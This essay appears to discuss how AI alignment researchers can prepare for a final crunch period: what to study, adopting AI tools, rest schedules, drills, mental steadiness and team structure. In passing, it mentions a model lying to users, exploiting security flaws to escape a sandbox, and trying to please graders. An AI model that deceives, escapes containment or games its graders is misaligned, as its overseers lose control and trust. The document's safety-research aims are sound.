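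Nobody has defined "doing what users intend" as exactly as memory safety. Engineers could prove that the software running a language model is memory-safe, and the model could still lie to its users. In Tyre's setup, the meta AI was supposed to find the principles first, so the theorem prover would come in after the hardest part. In the meantime, proofs are well worth having because they can rule out some of the security flaws a model might use to escape the sandbox.

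### What to learn and how to practice

Tyre's list of subjects to learn in advance starts with the safe choices: machine learning, interpretability, and the mathematics of intelligence, such as probability theory and causality. It then adds neuroscience, geopolitics, computer security and mechanism design (designing rules that produce good results from self-interested people), each with a question mark. The commenter jungofthewon wanted more subjects about people and society. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 looks like*, suggested public speaking, persuasion and debate.

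Tyre's list marks computer security with a question mark, which is no longer warranted now that AI systems have attacked real websites. Mechanism design was also a good choice, because writing a grader for a model that tries to please graders is much like writing rules for a self-interested person. But the list leaves out evolutionary biology, the source of the Price equation.

That omission slightly supports the proposal of John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, to practice on many different problems instead of guessing which fields will matter. Someone who has worked on problems in biology, economics and software is more likely to recognize a familiar problem in a new field. But some subjects take years to learn, and a person who is merely good at learning won't become a computer security expert in the last three months. So it seems best for most people to learn the obvious fields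 first and then practice widely, and for a team to include a few specialists in the less obvious ones.

Kokotajlo also wanted official lists of known safety problems and strategies. When a company explained why its AI was safe, people could ask how the design dealt with each problem on the list. Companies have started writing such explanations, which they call safety cases, and Transluce's staff will be able to read OpenAI's documentation for them. A checklist seems particularly useful to people who have only six weeks. Kokotajlo's other suggestion was to rewrite the important arguments for skeptical, impatient AI researchers, whom an evaluator with bad news will have to convince.

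Tyre wanted research methods for noticing early that a line of research is going nowhere, finding blind spots, building effective teams, and looking at a problem without an existing theory getting in the way. Noticing early that research is going nowhere is hard even for very good researchers. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks. Anthropic's team did the same in 2026, and both may have done so too soon.

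People can practice these skills on small projects, where a mistake wastes weeks instead of years. One such project was the attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, done during ARENA, a course that trains people for technical alignment work. A field with little time left will depend on people being willing to publish disappointing results in a form others can check. vigji did this by releasing the code and all the test outputs along with the result.

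### Picking up new tools

Tyre expected powerful new AI tools to arrive once a month or faster near the end, and worried that people would take too long to use them fully. A simple calculation shows why the pace matters. Suppose a researcher normally produces one unit of work a week. Learning a tool takes c weeks with no output, and the tool lasts T weeks before something replaces it. Without the tool, the researcher produces T units in that time. With it, they produce (1 + g)(T − c), where g is the increase in weekly output. Learning the tool therefore pays only if:

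g > c / (T − c)

If a researcher spends two weeks learning a tool that lasts three years, a 1.3 percent increase in output is enough to make up for the time spent learning. If the tool lasts four weeks, it has to double the researcher's output. If it lasts two weeks, no improvement is large enough.

Cutting the learning time therefore becomes much more valuable near the end. Tyre suggested that some people should work full time on turning advances in AI into practical workflows and teaching them to researchers. If a good lesson cuts the learning time from two weeks to half a day, the four-week tool only has to raise output by about 2.6 percent to make up for the time spent learning it. Tyre also proposed research software that new tools could plug into, competitions to master unfamiliar tools, and an AI assistant for learning other AI tools. Tyre labeled the list, which also included trying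 new tools while on psychedelics, "probably bad". One commenter recommended keeping detailed records of one's work, so that a later AI could look through them and point out things like a paper one had missed. Starting this now takes little effort and doesn't depend on guessing what the tools will be.

Tools that take instructions in plain language have removed part of the problem. A researcher can give a new model a task within minutes, often through the same interface as the old one, which is more or less what Tyre hoped for. But learning which tasks to give it takes longer. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing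 the code that serves models to users.

That spread makes a big practical difference. If a task would take three hours by hand and a failed attempt is worth nothing, giving it to an agent saves time on average only if explaining the task and checking the result take less than three hours multiplied by the success rate. That limit is about two hours and 22 minutes at a 79 percent success rate, but only 45 minutes at 25 percent. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of task they have will often lose time by delegating it.

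Money is a problem too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Few outside groups can spend that much per person, so access to tools may become as unequal as access to models.

Researchers' knowledge of an agent also goes out of date. Someone who gave up on agents in March after watching them fail at most tasks would have missed their success rate doubling by October. A new tool that takes instructions in plain language is easy to start using, but people have to find out again what it is good for with every new model. The easiest way to prepare may be to keep a few dozen old tasks with known answers and run them on each new model.

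## Preparing the people: work, rest, drills and steadiness

Tyre also wanted researchers to be ready. One proposal was that they spend a week or a month every year doing research as if no cost were too large. In final crunch time, an hour of a good researcher's work could be worth far more than the money needed to save it, but few people have ever spent money that way, so most don't know which purchases would help. Tyre's example was a helper who is always at hand. The trial is meant to find out whether a helper would save a lot of time or just be one more thing to manage.

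A month would be a much better trial of a helper than a week. Suppose a new helper needs ten hours of explanation at the start and then saves the researcher an hour every working day. After a five-day week the researcher is still five hours behind and will probably decide that helpers are a waste of money, but after twenty working days the researcher is ten hours ahead. Repeating the trial every year also makes sense, because what money can buy changes. In 2021 the helper had to be a person, but by 2026 an AI agent could do part of the job.

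### Drills

Kokotajlo and others at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, had talked about holding "fire drills" but had never tried one when he described the idea. For a day or a week, everyone would pretend that something had happened. In his example, DeepMind has announced a system that can pass for a person in conversation and will demonstrate it in a week. Two journalists want interviews, and the AI safety community has an emergency meeting at five o'clock. Tyre's post gave Kokotajlo the idea of a "snap drill", in which a team tries to reach its goals for the next two months in one week.

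A fire drill mostly tests logistics, such as who speaks for the group and who can reach whom. It is useful and takes only a day. The snap drill would reveal more about research. A team that tries to fit two months of work into a week will soon find out which parts of its schedule were slack and which depend on waiting for an experiment to finish or for someone else to reply. But the team would be wrong to conclude that it could keep up that pace, since final crunch time is supposed to last months or years.

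Kokotajlo later used wargames in forecasting, including for *AI 2027*, a scenario he published with several coauthors in April 2025. In a wargame, people play governments and companies and see how their decisions interact. This can show that a plan relies on someone who won't cooperate, but it gives little evidence of whether a research team can do its own work in a hurry.

Kokotajlo's favorite idea is for people to occasionally imagine learning that very rapid AI progress is about to begin, and think through what they would do. Kokotajlo expected this to help even if none of the imagined scenarios came true. The exercise is similar to Hadshar's advice to keep plans ready for particular events. It needs no organizing, and of the ideas here it seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

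### How often to rest

Working as much as possible usually doesn't maximize research output. An extra working day adds that day's output but leaves the person more tired on the other days. Someone who produces 10 units a day for six days produces 60 units a week. If working the seventh day lowers every day's output to 8 units, the total falls to 56.

Tyre mentioned that Yudkowsky had mused that it might be best to take two days of rest between research days. During a year of AI work, Yudkowsky had taken every other day off because he couldn't think that hard two days in a row.

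Some simple arithmetic shows what the musing requires. Let *a* be a day's output when someone works every day, *b* the output of a day that follows one rest day, and *c* the output of a day that follows two. The averages per calendar day are then:

- working every day: a
- working every second day: b / 2
- working every third day: c / 3

So working every third day yields more than working daily only if c is more than 3a, and more than working alternate days only if c is more than 1.5b. If a is 1, b is 2.2 and c is 3.1, only the first condition holds, and working every third day yields slightly more per calendar day than working daily (1.03 against 1) but less than working alternate days (1.1). Most people already take weekends off, which lowers the threshold. To beat an ordinary five-day week, a day after two rest days has to produce more than 15/7 (about 2.1) times as much as an average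 weekday.

That is still a lot. It might be true of the hardest thinking, where a tired person may get nowhere, but it is hard to believe of debugging, reading papers or writing up results, which take up much of a researcher's time.

A week that mixes hard and easy work avoids the problem. *So, the conclusion is that a 2-day workweek is more productive* describes one person's schedule, which has a single intense sprint of about two days, with time blocked for exercise and friends. Thursday is for writing up and meetings, Friday is for whatever slipped, and the weekend is free. The hard thinking happens on rested days, and easier work fills some of the days that Yudkowsky's cadence would leave empty. One person's routine doesn't show that the same week would suit others.

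Tyre wanted people to get better at resting, and the kind of rest matters. *Rest Days vs Recovery Days*, by someone who had gone through burnout, distinguishes days of real rest from recovery days, when a person is too worn out to rest properly. Someone who spends both free days recovering from exhaustion may be no fresher on the third day than other people are on a normal Monday. For that person *c* would be low, even if the same cadence worked well for someone who started rested.

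### Finding the right schedule

Tyre suggested that people find their best cadence by something like a binary search, trying one schedule and then another and narrowing the range each time. Noisy research output makes this difficult. Suppose a researcher's weekly output has a standard deviation of half its average, and one schedule is 10 percent better than another. For a difference of that size to be twice its standard error, the researcher would need about 200 weeks on each schedule, or nearly eight years in total. If one schedule is 50 percent better, eight weeks on each are enough. Both estimates assume the researcher can judge each week's work as soon as the week ends, but it may take a year to find out whether an idea was good.

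Binary search is especially unreliable when comparisons are noisy, because it discards half the remaining options after each comparison and never returns to them. If each of three comparisons is right 70 percent of the time, all three are right only about a third of the time.

New habits can also work for a while simply because they are new. One LessWrong user began taking every other day off and was delighted with the results after a week and a half. The user gave it up after several months, partly because it clashed with classes, and said that new techniques tended to stop working after a while.

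So a personal trial can detect a very large effect, which Yudkowsky's cadence would have if it worked, but for anything smaller people need evidence beyond their own trial. There is good data on factory workers. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analyzed records from a British munitions factory during the First World War. An investigator recorded the average hours and output of four groups of workers, most of them women, doing jobs such as milling screw threads. Most munitions workers were on piece rates, so factories carefully counted what they made. The records give 122 weekly observations, ranging from 24 to 72.5 hours of actual work.

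Below 49 hours a week, output was proportional to hours worked. Above that, each extra hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. Workers produced about as much in 56 hours as in 70. For the same total hours, they produced about 10 percent less in weeks without a free Sunday. By these estimates, 48 hours spread over six days yielded slightly more than 70 hours spread over seven.

These people were working in an emergency. The army wanted as many shells as it could get, and the government had suspended the limits on working hours, so men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A government committee then looked into these hours and advised shortening them, on the grounds that this would not reduce output.

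The exact numbers are uncertain because few of the observations lie beyond the peak. Pencavel's safer conclusion is that above 60 hours, output hardly responds to hours at all. The hours also weren't assigned at random; they varied with military demand, illness and shortages of material. But the figures may well understate the damage from long hours, because workers who fell ill weren't there to be counted. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, also argues that a long week leaves workers too little time to recover, so the next week's work suffers.

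It is uncertain how much of this applies to research. A tired researcher may pick the wrong problem, and it could take months for anyone to notice, whereas a drop in a tired machinist's output can be counted the same day. This suggests that the best number of hours is lower for research. But researchers also have more varied work and often love it, which may raise the number. LessWrong users disagree about this. One thought that people who keep working 70 hours a week do worse than they would with fewer, and that thinking gets worse quickly after 40. Another, who works about 60, replied that this contradicted personal experience and asked for serious evidence.

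UVA Darden's *Time to Get Some Rest* describes Baucells and Zhao's model of fatigue in mental work. They calculated that someone who grades exams for ten hours without a break will finish 15. With three 45-minute breaks, the same person will work seven and a half hours and finish 19. These figures depend on assumptions about how fatigue builds up, and nobody timed real graders.

I would therefore not treat 49 or 63 hours as limits for a researcher.

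The general pattern is more likely to carry over: long hours bring diminishing returns, and a full day off reduces output less than it appears to.

### Keeping a clear head

Tyre worried that people who believe the future of the world depends on the next few months might start deceiving themselves, or become manic or depressed. Tyre wanted people to develop an unnamed virtue, roughly the ability to see how bad things are and still make good decisions. Tyre wasn't sure how anyone would develop it, but wondered whether meditation might help, or even tests that put one's life at risk.

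Nora Ammann replied that the skill needed depends on how long the emergency lasts. In a crisis of minutes or hours, people need to stay level-headed, as an emergency doctor does. People who do such work had told Ammann that some people freeze and others start functioning, and that most people reliably do one or the other. Drills might help, because someone who has practiced a task enough can do it almost automatically. But Ammann didn't know how much people could improve and wasn't keen on a lot of drilling, since few of the situations that matter are likely to be this short. Ammann also warned that anyone experimenting with very intense situations should be very careful because they can cause psychological harm, which is a strong reason not to risk one's life for practice.

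Ammann thought the problem is harder over weeks or months, because people have to work out what to do as well as do it, and habit is little help. In the first few months of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, people had to manage their energy, and doing well depended surprisingly often on whether the group could communicate, delegate and find others with the right skills. Ammann suggested collecting lessons from people who had worked on urgent COVID projects. Over a few years the difficulties are similar, with the added strain of living with great uncertainty while so much is at stake.

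Final crunch time would last months to years, so Ammann's longer timescales apply. This makes the COVID suggestion more useful than a fire drill, though people would have to act on it before they forget the details.

Kokotajlo asked whether any military used meditation in its training, since soldiers need to think clearly under pressure. Kaj Sotala answered with a news report about mindfulness training in several armed forces, including a study of special forces. Kokotajlo was unimpressed because he had hoped for an army that used the practice across much of its force. His reaction is fair, since a few trial programs prove very little. But wide adoption wouldn't prove much either, because armies can adopt things that don't work, so the study is better evidence.

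That study, *Mindfulness training as cognitive training in high-demand cohorts* (Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues, 2018), covered 120 men from two American special operations units. One group had eight hours of mindfulness classes spread over four weeks, another had the same classes in two weeks, and a third had none. The researchers tested everyone at the start and about eight weeks later. In an attention test, the men had to press a key for every digit except 3. In a memory test, they had to remember faces or shoes while looking at distracting pictures, some of combat.

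Only the four-week group improved on the tests, and the gains were small. Its accuracy on the memory test rose by about 2.5 percentage points. Both trained groups reported fewer everyday lapses of attention, but they knew they had been trained. The researchers assigned the men by unit instead of individually and gave the third group no alternative activity, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the results. Zanesco and colleagues call the findings preliminary. They also describe earlier studies of soldiers preparing to deploy, in which attention and memory declined less among those who had mindfulness training. Limiting that kind of decline is closer to what a researcher would need over several hard months.

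None of these tests measures self-deception or despair. Someone who is good at not pressing a key may still refuse to admit that a research program has failed. Mindfulness training is worth trying for those who like it, but these tests give little reason to think it produces Tyre's unnamed virtue.

Kokotajlo also suggested that armies may mostly select steady people rather than train people to be steady. Research groups could do something similar by deciding in advance who will be in charge in a crisis. This fits what Ammann had heard about people who freeze, and it takes little effort. But a group may not know which of its people are steady until something goes wrong.

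### Living in an emergency

People who think crunch time has already begun, as Yudkowsky did, may be tempted to give up everything else. Anna Salamon, a cofounder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, had met people who were putting parts of their lives on hold because of AI. Her 2022 post *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* gives two tests for when that makes sense.

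The first is how long the emergency will last. People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, running up debts or calling in favors, but at the expense of what they can do later. Skipping a night's sleep may be sensible if the problem has to be dealt with in the next five hours, but a normal night's sleep is probably better if it will take a year.

The second test is how well people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly how extra hours at a dull job will help. When nobody knows what will help, general abilities, friendships and wide reading are more likely to prove useful than whatever people gave them up for. Salamon thought this was true of AI risk, because the most dangerous period might be two years away or more than thirty, and people had only a poor understanding of how to make AI safe. So she opposed people burning themselves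 out or setting aside their hopes for a partner or children.

Tyre's premise matters for the second test. If researchers learn what to do only in the last stretch, sacrifices make more sense then than earlier, and people who exhaust themselves early do so when they know least about how to help. The first test applies even then, because two years is far too long to go without proper sleep.

Emergencies can also be attractive. One reviewer of Salamon's post admitted being drawn to situations in which "all the moves are forced moves", because an emergency leaves no awkward choices. That appeal is a bad reason to treat the next ten years as an emergency. Salamon allowed that an alarm can also wake people up and make them drop pointless obligations. She suggested judging the effect by how they live afterward. The alarm has probably done them good if they exercise, study and face uncomfortable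 facts, but probably not if they live on stimulants and have no time to read a textbook.

One alignment researcher spent a year often feeling exhausted and rushed, which probably reduced how much useful work they did. They then planned for about four more years before the final stretch and sensibly decided to treat them like the start of a college degree. Each month is about 2 percent of that time, which is too much to waste, but there is still time to learn things that have no immediate use.

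### Teams and reserves

Since so much depends on the group, people may need to prepare together. The commenter TsviBT pointed to small teams whose members have built trust beforehand. Trust saves time in a crisis because people can rely on a colleague's result without redoing it and call a plan bad without starting a feud. It is also much easier to build in a small team. Five people form 10 pairs, while fifty form 1,225, most of which will never work on anything difficult together.

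Vanilla_cabs proposed the reserve of people who would join only once crunch time was official. Even with a trusted signal, these reservists would arrive as strangers at the busiest time. They would be most useful for work that is easy to hand over, such as raising money, handling the press or securing computers. If they joined a research team for the week or month of Tyre's yearly trial, both sides could learn what they can do for each other, and they would already know each other when crunch time came.

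Another commenter, fT3g0, raised the idea of everyone working as one company. This could reduce duplicated work and make it easier to move people where they are needed. But one company can also commit everyone to the same wrong approach, which is a serious danger while nobody knows which alignment work will help. Several small teams that trust each other enough to share bad results would keep some of the benefits, and someone would already be working on a different approach if the main one failed.
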